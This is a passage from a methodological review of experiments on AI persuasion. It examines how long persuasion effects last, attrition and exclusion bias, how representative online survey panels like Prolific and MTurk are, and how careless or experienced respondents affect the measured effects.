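Follow-up surveys show that much of the change fades within weeks, but some persists. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the levers study again after one month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. A similar share of the effect of Chen and colleagues' chatbot remained after five weeks, about 5 points out of 13.

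Early evidence had suggested more lasting effects. The 2024 experiments in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* followed participants for two months. *Just the Facts* reproduced the immediate effect, but its main outcome was belief straight after the conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested dialogues about recent events, such as the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, and included a follow-up after about a month. At follow-up, participants who had talked with the debunking AI scored 3.33 points lower than the control group on a general measure of conspiracy belief. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 6.57, so the lasting effect on this broad measure could be close to zero.

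The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the three attitude studies, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
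| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI still led by 1.5 points, but only about a seventh of its effect remained. The donation effect did not last either. About four and a half months after the charity study, participants received another £1 and again decided how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that decision. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, which gave them more freedom in how they analysed it.

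The results suggest that the decline slows. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months and about 0.01% after ten, but around 14% of the AI's effect in the contest remained. Some of the change seems to fade quickly while a small part lasts, although the studies used different models and issues.

### What persistence does and does not rule out

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or by participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear. A person who raised a rating out of politeness in November has little reason to remember doing so the following September. But people may recall their earlier answer and repeat it to appear consistent. An invitation from the same researchers, with the same questions, may also remind them of the answers the researchers seemed to want.

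Even if the remaining 1.9 points are entirely real, they don't show that the original 12.9 were. Let T be the real change in opinion straight after the conversation, D the change that people only reported, and s the share of the real change that survives. If the reported part disappears completely,

T + D = 12.9 and s × T = 1.9

One solution is T = 12.9, D = 0 and s = 0.15, which means that all the change was real and most of it faded. Another is T = 5, D = 7.9 and s = 0.38, which means that most of the first effect was a change in people's answers but not in their opinions. The follow-up result is consistent with both, so it can't show which is right. For the same reason, an effect that vanishes doesn't prove that the first answers were insincere, because people also forget arguments and hear opposing ones.

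Persistence can also test whether participants accepted claims without much thought, because earlier research on persuasion found that opinion changes tend to fade sooner when people have given them little thought. AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its initial size as the effect of human persuaders did, even though AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to argue back. However, the human effect at follow-up was too small to measure its share well.

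### People who do not return

A follow-up includes only those who answer the second invitation. In the three attitude studies, 2,782 people returned, about 69% of the 4,055 in the main analysis. If the people who return are those who enjoyed the conversation or care about politics, the result may be accurate for them but wrong for the participants as a whole.

Bias also arises when the conversation affects who returns for the follow-up. In this invented example, AI has no lasting effect. At follow-up, half of each group would give a rating of 60 and the other half 40, so the true average is 50 in both groups.

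| Group | Return rate among those at 60 | Return rate among those at 40 | Overall return rate | Average among those who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50.0 |
| AI | 80% | 60% | 70% | 51.4 |

The study would report a lasting effect of 1.4 points where none exists. The overall return rates are identical, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. If the people at 40 had also given lower ratings before the conversation, adjusting for those first ratings would remove some of the bias. This adjustment would not help if the people who returned and those who stayed away differed only after the conversation.

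The levers study estimated persistence only among people who answered both surveys. In the contest with human experts, return rates were similar for people who had talked with AI and with humans. AI's lead also held when the researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups, and when they calculated how much the people who didn't return could have changed it. Those checks support the 1.5-point lead over humans, but they don't address the 1.9-point effect, which depends on a comparison with the control group.

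### Harms that researchers cannot stage

Researchers cannot ethically persuade people to gamble away their savings, commit a crime or hurt someone. Akbulut and colleagues say causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, and they treat small apparent losses as a sign of larger risks. The investment funds and supplements in their study were fictitious, and participants had to watch a video and pass a quiz at the end to make sure they understood this. Other serious choices can be studied but have received less attention. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest vaccination, voting and large or regular donations as outcomes for future work.

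The effect is probably smaller on the gravest acts than on petitions, because people have more to lose, they usually have time to reconsider, and relatives, banks or the police may step in. Few people are also close to being willing to act. In the bottom row of the earlier model, the conversation that added 19 percentage points to an easy action added about half a point to a very costly one.

But that increase of half a percentage point made the act nearly five times as common. In a study with 1,000 people per group, there would be about one case in the control group and six in the AI group, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. An average that looks harmless in a panel can therefore hide a serious increase in a rare act.

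Real manipulation also differs from a study in whom it targets and how long it lasts. A fraudster can choose lonely or desperate people, stay in contact for months and ask for a little more each time, and needs only a few of them to comply. Panel studies average the effect over everyone who signed up, and participants usually have only one short conversation. These studies could overstate AI's power to make an ordinary person do something dangerous while understating its power over the people most at risk.

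## Who joins a panel and what repeated participation does to them

People join a panel to earn money by answering questions, and those who stay take part in many studies. They may have differed from the public when they joined, and they also learn from the studies they complete. Either of these can change how persuasive an AI appears to be.

### When an unrepresentative sample biases an effect

A panel with too many graduates will give a wrong estimate of support for a policy if graduates like the policy more than other people do. It will give a wrong estimate of a chatbot's effect only if graduates are also easier or harder to persuade. For a trait that divides people into two groups, the error is

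error = (share with the trait in the panel − share in the population) × (effect on people with the trait − effect on people without it)

In an invented example, graduates make up 60% of a panel and 40% of the population. If the chatbot moves everyone by 10 points, the two groups don't differ and the panel's estimate has no error. If it moves graduates by 8 points and others by 12, the panel's estimate is off by 0.2 × (8 − 12) = −0.8 points.

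People differ in many traits at once, including some that nobody has measured. The general version of the formula is

error = r × s × v

Here r is the correlation between a person's chance of being in the sample and the chatbot's effect on that person, s is the standard deviation of the effect across people, and v is the standard deviation of the chance of being in the sample divided by its average. With r = 0.1, s = 10 points and v = 2, the error is 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2 points. The error is zero, even for a very unusual panel, if the chatbot affects everyone equally (s = 0) or if its effect is uncorrelated with the chance of being in the sample (r = 0).

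Researchers can correct for a trait by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but only if they know that the trait matters, measure it in the sample and know how common it is in the population. This is much easier to do for age than for how much people enjoy arguing with strangers.

### The same experiments on different samples

The most direct test of whether panel results generalise is to run the same experiment on an online panel and on a representative sample. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) reanalysed 27 such pairs in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*. Most of the original experiments drew their representative sample from a panel that the research company GfK had recruited through random telephone numbers and addresses, giving internet access to those who lacked it. The repeats followed identical procedures with MTurk workers.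 Most of the experiments tested how a message or a piece of information changed social and political attitudes.

Coppock and colleagues compared effects in the original and MTurk samples within 16 groups, defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. Of 393 comparisons, 59 (15%) showed a significant difference between the samples, while chance alone would produce about 5%. No comparison showed significant effects in opposite directions.

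The samples could have agreed because people react much alike, or because their reactions differ in ways unrelated to joining MTurk. To find out which, Coppock and colleagues compared how groups of people reacted within each experiment. If a message moves older people more than younger ones, it should do so in both samples. But the groups that reacted most in the original sample were mostly not the ones that reacted most on MTurk, and nearly all groups were close to the experiment's overall average. Much of the variation between groups therefore looked like noise, and the researchers concluded that the samples agreed mainly because the effects were similar across people.

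The groups were small, however, and the researchers expected larger samples to reveal differences. The paper's headline figure of 101,745 survey responses also overstates the amount of evidence, although the estimates still stand. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* (2026) reports that this total counts some survey waves several times, once for each experiment they included, and that the analyses used 69,599 observations. For one pair of experiments, the analyses used 640 of a reported 5,243.

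Agreement between samples can be weaker when treatments are expected to work differently in different groups. Across 40 pairs of effects from 12 pairs of studies, the correlation between MTurk and national samples was 0.85, and Mullinix and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 in a set of 20 experiments. But when Krupnikov and Levine chose treatments that they expected to vary by group, the correlation between MTurk and a sample from the polling company YouGov was only 0.41. Even when the correlation is high, the effects can differ in size. Peyton and colleagues report that in the set with the 0.85 correlation, the median MTurk effect was 66% of the original.

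Coppock and McClellan (2019), in *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*, similarly tested the marketplace Lucid by repeating five experiments with 3,504 people whom Lucid had selected to match the US census. Four gave results broadly like the originals, including the finding that Americans support more spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare".

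The exception was the experiment closest to AI persuasion, which tried to correct the false rumour that Barack Obama's healthcare law would create "death panels" to decide when patients should die. Average belief in the rumour was almost the same in both samples (−0.17 and −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1), yet the corrections that had worked in 2010 had little effect on Lucid's members in 2016. Coppock and McClellan doubt that these members were unusually stubborn, because the original sample was also an online convenience sample. They think it more likely that opinions about the law had hardened over six years. If so, even a perfectly representative sample would give results that go out of date, at least on a live political issue.

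Peyton and colleagues replicated 12 study designs on Lucid during the pandemic to test whether results hold when the respondents and their living conditions change suddenly. Academic researchers bought 729,284 completed responses from Lucid in 2019 and 2,185,387 in 2020, and Lucid's suppliers struggled to find enough new people. Ten of the designs replicated in sign and significance, one replicated in part, and one, on misperceptions of foreign aid, failed to replicate.

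The overall average, 73% of the original effect size, makes the replicated effects look larger than they were. One experiment, in which people chose between pairs of invented immigrants, supplied 41 of the 69 estimates, and its effects averaged 87% of their original size. The other estimates, from experiments more like persuasion studies, averaged 48% (corrected from 49% in *Errata for Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022)*). The 73% and 48% averages leave out four estimates that changed sign, so they understate the shrinkage. The replications support using panels to find out whether a message works and in which direction, but give much weaker support for the exact size of its effect in points.

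### How far this carries over to AI persuasion

Coppock and McClellan thought that few theories exclude the kind of people who take online surveys, with the possible exception of theories whose predictions depend on digital literacy. A theory of how chatbots persuade could easily be one of these. The 27 pairs of experiments don't help here because the researchers compared groups by ordinary demographic and political traits, none of which measures experience with AI.

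In the levers study, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved more than average, so a panel's mix of starting opinions affects the average persuasion measured. A left-leaning panel contains too few people who disagree with left-wing arguments and too many who disagree with right-wing ones. The levers study used both kinds of argument in roughly equal numbers, so these errors should partly offset each other in its overall average, but they would not in a study of one policy.

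Researchers can check for this by reporting the effect separately for people with different first ratings, then weighting the results to match the distribution in a good opinion poll. But few polls cover hundreds of narrow issues, and the weighting would not correct for other differences between panel members and members of the public who gave the same first rating.

### Prolific members know more about AI

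In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to AI minds, gave the same survey to two groups of American adults. Prolific supplied the first group of 1,510 people through its "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. The second group of 1,099 came from Ipsos and several other panels, with quotas that also covered region, education and income. The samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions about AI.

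| Trait or opinion | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |
| Worked with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Believed that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Supported a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Had a bachelor's or higher degree | 39% | 51% |
| Was atheist, agnostic or without a religion | 22% | 36% |

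The Prolific sample also saw less risk in AI, and it was more liberal despite the political quota. Adjusting for differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not close the gaps in attitudes, so Prolific's members also differ from the other sample in some way the survey did not measure. Together, those traits explained 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI and 8% of the gap in support for caution about sentient AI. On the other four measures, they predicted a gap in the opposite direction from the one that appeared.

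The Ipsos sample is an imperfect standard because its members had also volunteered for online panels, and the quotas made them resemble the census on only six traits. Some of the gap could also come from differences in how carefully the two samples answered. By the researchers' rough estimate, Ipsos costs 40% to 50% more than Prolific and may take twice as long, which helps explain why researchers still use the cheaper panel.

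These results don't contradict those of Coppock and colleagues, who compared effects, whereas the Sentience Institute compared opinions. A difference in opinion between two samples isn't enough to predict how far a message would move either of them. In the table, however, the samples differ most in a trait that could plausibly affect persuasion by an AI.

Familiarity with chatbots could make people harder to persuade. Regular users have seen them confidently state false things, so they may discount a fluent list of statistics. They may also have already encountered the model's standard arguments, in which case any persuasion happened before the study began. Newcomers have had neither experience and may be impressed that a machine can argue.

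Experience with chatbots could also make panelists easier to persuade. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work and finds it mostly right has a reason to believe it about housing policy. Regular users also know how to ask for evidence or raise an objection, which gives the model more to respond to. Newcomers may spend the conversation testing whether the chatbot is real, or stop after a few words.

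The size of the possible error is easier to work out than its direction. Suppose the conversation moves people who have talked with an AI before by 8 points and everyone else by 12. With the shares in the table, the average effect would be 9.4 points on Prolific and 10.8 in the other sample. If the effects were swapped, the averages would be 10.6 and 9.2. In both cases, familiarity has a fairly strong influence but the error is only 1.4 points, which is too small to make a persuasive chatbot look unpersuasive. It could still reverse the ranking of two models whose effects differ by one point, if familiarity affected them differently.

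The shares date from 2024, and the gap may have narrowed as more people have tried chatbots. A persuasion study can ask about AI use before the conversation and estimate the effect separately for heavy users, light users and people who have never used a chatbot. The last group will be small on Prolific, so researchers would have to recruit extra people, perhaps by telephone.

### What respondents learn from earlier studies

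A non-naive respondent is someone whose experience of many earlier studies shapes their answers. They can recognise a design after a few screens, guess the hypothesis, spot an attention check or remember the materials. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Jesse Chandler and his colleagues, who studied MTurk in the early 2010s.

Psychologists reuse popular study materials, and a substantial share of the 300 workers whom Chandler's team surveyed said they had seen some of them before. These included "trolley problems" about sacrificing one person to save several, and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. The most active workers were the most likely to remember these materials.

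Participants' memory of earlier studies can change what a question measures. A common test of reflective thinking has people work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Chandler's team gave 100 workers this test and a new one that used the same kind of trick in different words. Scores on the familiar test had a correlation of 0.23 with the number of earlier jobs a worker had done for the researchers, compared with 0.04 for the new test. Experienced workers had apparently learned the answers without becoming more reflective. A persuasion study that used the familiar test to find out whether careful thinkers resist chatbots would therefore partly be comparing experienced participants with new ones.

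Workers also learned from each other. In the survey, 28% of workers read forums or blogs about MTurk, although only about 13% had ever seen a discussion of what a research study contained. Forum members mostly discussed pay and which customers rejected work. They also shared some information about attention checks, because failing one could cost a worker the fee, and even forums that deleted details of studies allowed warnings about these checks. An experienced worker can therefore pass an attention check without reading the rest of the study carefully.

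As far as this evidence goes, experience doesn't make people careless. Workers who had done more jobs were no more likely to answer at random, and the most active were less likely than others to watch television or chat online during the survey. In a persuasion study, this attention would raise the measured effect, since people who read the chatbot's messages are more likely to be persuaded by them.

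Experienced participants who guess the hypothesis could also raise the measured effect by giving the answers the researchers seem to want, though the experiments on demand effects suggest a modest shift at most. But participants who have already argued with several persuasive chatbots may recognize the approach and pay little attention to another list of facts. An experienced sample can therefore produce an effect that is too large or too small, and the balance may differ between studies.

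### Smaller effects the second time

Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, invited people who had completed 12 experimental tasks online to repeat them a few days, a week or a month later. Some were in the same condition as before, and others were in a different one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, the average effect fell from 0.82 standard deviations to 0.63, a drop of 23%.

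The fall was largest among people who switched conditions, likely because they had now seen both versions. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, one version describes a programme as saving 200 of them, and the other describes the same programme as letting 400 die. People usually take more risks after reading the second version. A person who remembers the first may notice that the numbers match and give the same answer as before, which would remove the effect for that person. This explanation is a guess. Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence of the mechanism and mentioned practice, further thought about the task and changes in motivation as possibilities.

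Boyes (2016), in *Brain power*, quotes the researchers' warning that asking people whether they have done a study before misses some repeat participants, including some whose behaviour had changed a great deal. Chandler and colleagues recommend tracking participation through account records. Where that is impossible, they suggest using new materials, or larger samples to make up for the smaller effect. Larger samples restore the chance of detecting an effect, but the measured effect is still smaller.

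The 23% figure doesn't carry over directly to AI persuasion, because Chandler's participants repeated identical tasks, while someone who returns to a persuasion study may discuss a different policy with a different model. If the policy is the same, the second conversation probably adds less than the first, because the person has already heard the best arguments and some of the earlier change may remain. That leftover change leaves less room for a new effect, but it doesn't by itself create a false difference between the AI group and the control group, because random assignment spreads it evenly across them.

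### A few people supply many of the answers

Panels look larger than they are because a small share of members do a large share of the jobs. Chandler's team pooled 16,408 completed jobs from 132 academic studies on MTurk and found that 7,498 workers had done them, with the busiest 10% completing 41%. When the team then posted its survey under a new account name, so that workers could not be following a requester they knew, people from the busiest 10% still made up about a quarter of the sample.

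Lucid's respondents took fewer surveys on average, but their activity was just as unevenly distributed. Those in Coppock and McClellan's sample reported taking an average of 4.28 surveys a month. The 98% who took fewer than one a day averaged 2.43, which implies that the other 2% averaged roughly 95 and took about 44% of all the surveys. These figures are self-reported, and the 95 is sensitive to rounding, but they show that a sample can consist mostly of casual members while a few very active ones take a large share of a marketplace's surveys.

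A panel's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to how often researchers recruit the same people. Amazon claimed more than 500,000 MTurk workers, but Coppock and McClellan cite an estimate that a given laboratory could reach only about 7,300 active ones at any one time. MTurk has since closed (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026), but the same uneven activity can arise on any panel whose members choose how many studies to take.

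Follow-up surveys can skew a sample further toward experienced participants. A year after their survey, Chandler's team invited the same workers to another study, and 44% took part. The rate was 29% among workers with no known earlier job for the researchers, 59% among those with at least one, and 75% among the busiest tenth. If Prolific's members behave similarly, participants in a follow-up testing whether AI persuasion lasts for months are more experienced, on average, than those in the original study.

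### Reuse in AI persuasion studies

The levers study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, an average of 1.8 each. Of these responses, 34,620 (45%) came from people who had already taken part in the same project. In Prolific's case study, Denison nevertheless describes "over 76,000 participants".

If software randomly assigns each response afresh to the AI or control group, repeat participation does not stop the groups from being comparable. But 77,000 responses from 42,000 people give less information about how people vary than responses from 77,000 different people would. Repeat participants also already know how the study works.

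Chandler's result can be used for a rough upper estimate of how much repeat participation lowers the measured effect. If the effect were 23% smaller in the 45% of responses that were repeats, the average would be about 10% too low, and the study's average effect of 9.4 points would correspond to 10.5 among first-time participants. The true error is probably smaller if returning participants talked about new issues, and repeat participation could even raise the measured effect if they read more carefully. Researchers can settle this with data from such a study by estimating the treatment effect separately for first and later responses, because random assignment applies within each set. They should also check whether the people who come back were easier to persuade from the start.

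Reuse between projects is harder to see. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three large projects on Prolific, trying to persuade 42,357, 14,779 and 6,923 people in studies of British politics, petitions or charity. Together they reached between 42,357 different people, if the overlap was as large as possible, and 64,059, if nobody took part in more than one project. The totals alone cannot narrow this range. Other teams also recruit from the same membership.

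Suppose, for illustration, that Prolific had 100,000 active British members, all equally likely to join any study, and that the membership never changed. After the levers study, 42% of the people in any later British sample would already have taken part in that study. The share would be higher if some members joined studies more often than others, and lower if new members joined Prolific.

Some participants may also be paid to judge AI output. Denison contrasts the levers study with "a typical survey or annotation task". Annotation means labelling or rating material, often to train AI systems. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 31% of the Prolific sample said they worked with AI, but that could include using office software as well as rating jobs. Someone who spends hours looking for errors in chatbot replies may be unusually hard to fool. They may also have helped train models to give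 the replies people prefer, in which case the study tests the model on the kind of person whose preferences shaped it. Researchers could ask about such work in one question before the conversation starts.

Prolific drew on its waitlist for the levers study, which makes it useful to compare newcomers with long-standing members. People just off the waitlist would have had little or no experience on Prolific, though some may have belonged to other panels. If the chatbot persuaded them about as much as it persuaded long-standing members of similar age, education and politics, experience would be a minor concern. A large gap in either direction would mean that the effect depends on how much experience the panel's members have.

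### Persuaders who practise on the panel

Persuaders can also adapt to the panel. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and expert humans, debaters practised on other Prolific members before competing. They could use this practice to learn how to hold the attention of someone typing for pay, how long a message that person will read and which opening lines don't work.

Practising on Prolific made the contest fairer, since debaters used to speaking on a stage would otherwise have done worse merely because they were new to text chat. But the human results therefore come from persuaders who had prepared for this audience. Their skill may not carry over to a doorstep or a family dinner, and a debater who has never practised on Prolific would probably do worse there than the published figures suggest.

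AI systems can be fitted to a panel more thoroughly. The reward model in the levers study learned what persuades people from earlier conversations with participants. The researchers tested the system on new conversations, which guards against memorising, but these were also with paid survey-takers. If these people respond unusually well to dense factual messages, for instance because they are used to reading instructions closely, the reward model will have learned to favour such messages, and part of the system's advantage will disappear with another audience. Running the same system, without further training, on people recruited outside any panel would show how much of the advantage remains.

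## Careless, dishonest and missing respondents

Some panel members skim the questions, click at random, lie to qualify for a study, open several accounts or answer as a joke. These problems predate language models, and most of them make AI look less persuasive than it is, because answers unrelated to the chatbot's arguments can't change in response to them. Researchers usually delete these respondents' data, which can bias the result more than keeping it would.

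### What bad answers do to a persuasion effect

Random answers usually shrink a measured effect, but they can look like persuasion when a study has no control group. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had a human or OpenAI's model o3 try to get a Prolific participant, the target, to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. They compared the success rates with 7.5%, the best a persuader could expect from revealing facts at random to a perfectly logical target. But a target who ignored the conversation and picked at random would choose the persuader's proposal a third of the time, which is close to the 34% to 35% success rate of human persuaders in the second experiment. The targets in the analysis almost never chose a worse proposal than a perfectly logical player would have, so random picking was probably rare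 among them. In a more careless sample, random picking could make a useless persuader look effective.

False claims of eligibility matter most when a study recruits a rare group. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) describes a study which concluded that more than half of its MTurk participants had wrongly reported being colour-blind. Careless respondents can also end up in a rare group without meaning to lie. Suppose that 5% of a panel click at random, that half of them happen to say they believe a conspiracy theory, and that 10% of everyone else really believes it. Screening for believers would admit 12 people in every 100, of whom 2.5 (about a fifth) would be random clickers. Asking people to name the theory and give evidence for it, as Costello and colleagues did, makes it harder for random clickers to get in. A deliberate liar could bias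 the effect in either direction, by keeping up the pretence and showing no effect or by dropping it after talking with the chatbot and appearing persuaded.

A person with two accounts may join the AI group with one and the control group with the other. If 5% of the control group have already talked with the chatbot through a second account and raised their ratings by 10 points as a result, the control average rises by 0.5 points and the measured effect falls by the same amount. Joke answers are often more extreme. If 1% of the AI group change their ratings from 100 to 0 as a joke, the group's average falls by 1 point.

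### People who always agree

Some careless respondents give much the same answer to every question. To detect them, *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) used 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Attentive respondents should agree with one and disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively. The table shows how many pairs had a statistically significant correlation in each direction.

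| Sample | People | Negative pairs | Positive pairs | Correlation for the talking pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudResearch Connect | 100 | 21 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Prolific | 100 | 23 | 0 | −0.48 |
| MTurk, open to all | 400 | 0 | 26 | 0.46 |
| The same, after screening | 211 | 0 | 18 | 0.29 |
| MTurk, experienced workers with high approval | 600 | 0 | 26 | 0.27 |
| The same, after screening | 232 | 1 | 7 | 0.02 |

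Over 96% of the pairs correlated positively in both full MTurk samples. Kay screened out people who answered in under two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This removed about half of the open sample and three-fifths of the experienced one, but did not restore the expected pattern.

Purely random clicking would only have pulled the correlations towards zero. They turned positive because some people repeated one answer, or alternated between neighbours such as "agree" and "strongly agree". If half a sample answers carefully, with a correlation of −0.6, and the other half gives identical answers to both statements, with a correlation of 1, the correlation in the whole sample is 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.2. (This assumes that both halves have the same average and spread.)

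A participant who rates every statement 80 both before and after the conversation only dilutes the effect, whichever group they are in. The problem is more serious if the conversation makes people careless. Suppose ten minutes of arguing tires 10% of the AI group, who then rate everything 90 instead of 50. The group's average rises by 4 points although nobody has changed their mind. This makes a chatbot that argues for the policy look more persuasive than it is, and one that argues against it look less persuasive. Wording half the statements in the opposite direction cancels the error, and an equally tiring control task should produce it in both groups.

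Yes-sayers can also create false findings about who is easy to persuade. If a survey asks people whether they trust AI and whether the chatbot changed their mind, people who agree with everything will say yes to both. The researchers may then conclude that trust makes people persuadable.

### Data quality on different platforms

Douglas and colleagues gave the same survey to between 496 and 575 people from each of five sources. To count as high quality, a respondent had to pass at least four of five attention checks, share neither an account nor a location with another participant, spend at least three minutes on the survey, leave no meaningless comments and vouch for their own data.

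| Measure | MTurk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality respondents | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |
| Knew which of three videos they had seen | 52% | 82% | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| Correlation between two answers to the same question | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Had a location that no other participant shared | 53% | 90% | 90% | 89% | Not used |
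| Cost per high-quality respondent | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | $0 |

Two honest people in the same building could fail the strict standard in the first row, so the Prolific figure doesn't mean that 32% were careless. On MTurk, nearly every account had its own identity number, but almost half shared a location with another account, which suggests duplicate accounts or people hiding their location.

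The video question is the closest to a persuasion study, because it tests whether people took in a message. People who didn't know the answer had a one-in-three chance of guessing it. Correcting for this leaves about 28% of the MTurk sample and 75% of the Prolific sample who knew the answer. If a message moved those people by 10 points and nobody else, the measured effect would be 2.8 points on MTurk and 7.5 on Prolific. This reduction is probably smaller in a conversation, where participants have to type replies, than with a video they can ignore.

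Unreliable answers also make studies more expensive because they increase the number of participants needed. A study that would need 5,000 people per group with only a final rating needs about 1,200 if it also collects an initial rating that correlates with the final one at 0.87, but about 3,500 if the correlation is 0.54.

None of the platforms funded the comparison. This matters because researchers at Prolific had published an earlier comparison that favoured their own company, in which they turned off many of CloudResearch's quality filters. They later added a second study with the filters on.

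CloudResearch's respondents in this comparison were themselves MTurk workers, whom the company had filtered. Hauser, Moss and colleagues report in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (2022) that the company assessed about 165,000 workers and blocked about 65,000. Several of these researchers work for CloudResearch, but Douglas and colleagues' independent results also suggest that the filters help. This gives some support to Cuskley and Sulik's argument in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (2024) that good online data depend on expertise and careful design. Kay's results suggest that the usual checks and approval ratings are not enough on their own.

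Most AI persuasion studies recruit on Prolific, so the worst of these figures don't apply to them. The MTurk results are more relevant to older persuasion experiments, which may have found small effects partly because some participants weren't reading.

### How removing people creates bias

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at assignment. If researchers later remove people for something the treatment can affect, the remaining groups may differ in more than the treatment. This is called post-treatment bias, and it is why Kane warns about checks that come after the treatment.

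Suppose that each group contains 500 supporters of a policy, who would rate it 70 without the chatbot, and 500 sceptics, who would rate it 30. The chatbot moves everyone by 4 points. At the end, 10% of both kinds of people in the control group fail an attention check, which leaves that group's average at 50. The result depends on who fails in the AI group:

| Who fails in the AI group | Supporters left | Sceptics left | AI group's average | Measured effect |
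|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of both | 450 | 450 | 54 | 4 |
| 10% of supporters, 40% of sceptics | 450 | 300 | 58 | 8 |
| 40% of supporters, 10% of sceptics | 300 | 450 | 50 | 0 |

Sceptics might fail attention checks more often out of annoyance, or supporters might because they have heard the arguments before. Excluding everyone who fails could double the estimated effect in the first case and make it disappear in the second.

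Adjusting for first ratings would remove the bias in this example, because those ratings show who was a sceptic, but it would not remove bias from a difference that arises during the conversation. Suppose everyone starts at 50, and the chatbot moves half the group by 8 points and the other half not at all. If 10% of the first half and 40% of the second are excluded for failing the check, the measured effect is 4.8 points instead of 4, and adjusting for first ratings cannot correct it because they are all the same.

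People who quit cause the same problem, even if researchers delete nobody's data. A long or irritating chatbot conversation can cause differential attrition, meaning dropout that differs between treatment and control, if the control group's task is short and pleasant. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* cites a collection of 88 MTurk studies, more than a fifth of which lost over 30% of their participants. Among 82 student samples in laboratories, 96% lost nobody. This gap may be due more to the setting than to the people, since another study found no significant difference in dropout between students and MTurk workers when both took part online.

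### Exclusions in two AI persuasion studies

Two Prolific studies from 2026 show how much of a sample can be lost. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tutorial on how language models work helps people resist them. Participants either took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI, then talked with a chatbot that sought a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial is the treatment, so the chatbot conversation is post-treatment.

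| Study | Reason for removal | Number removed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 469 people | Quit, or failed the first check | 156 | Mixed: the check came before treatment, but people could quit later |
| | Failed the second check | 37 | After treatment |
| | Exceeded the limit on conversation length | 2 | After treatment |
| Moore and colleagues, second experiment, 413 games | Game not completed | 47 | Mixed |
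| | Target's first choice was not the option of highest value | 182 | Before any message in that game |
| Moore and colleagues, third experiment, 422 games | Game not completed | 52 | Mixed |
| | Target's first choice was not the option of highest value | 224 | Before any message in that game |

Fan and colleagues analysed 274 (58%) of the 469 people who began the study. They found that the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so including the 37 people who failed the second check could easily make the result non-significant.

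That check also varied between scenarios. People in the charity scenario had to recognise the charity's name, while people the chatbot asked for money had to remember how much they could spend and halve it. The harder question may partly explain why the analysis included 106 people from the charity scenario and only 76 from the other. If the tutorial changed how closely people followed the chatbot, the check could have removed different kinds of people from the tutorial and comparison groups.

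In Moore and colleagues' second experiment, targets played a role with assigned likes and dislikes. The main exclusion dropped games in which the target's first choice didn't fit those preferences, which removed people who had misunderstood the task as well as careless ones. Targets made this choice before the persuader sent a message, so the exclusion is safer than one based on later behavior. But it is strictly pre-treatment only in a target's first game, because each target could play up to five games with the same kind of persuader, and first choices in later games came after earlier conversations.

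The third experiment used people's own preferences, which the researchers inferred from a survey. People's first choices did not match those preferences in 49% of completed games with human persuaders and 75% of those with o3. Earlier games may have contributed to this gap, as may chance, since only 79 people took part. Random choices would fail to match about 67% of the time, so the 75% rate suggests that the inferred preferences were a poor guide to what those people wanted.

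When persuaders could see the target's preferences, o3 succeeded in 94% of the remaining games and humans in 54%, though the figure for o3 is based on 18 games. When Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis with the excluded games restored, o3's lead in this condition remained significant, but o3 no longer did significantly better when it could see the preferences than when it couldn't.

Such heavy losses aren't inevitable. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition studies lost only about 4% of the responses they had randomised.

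### Remedies and their costs

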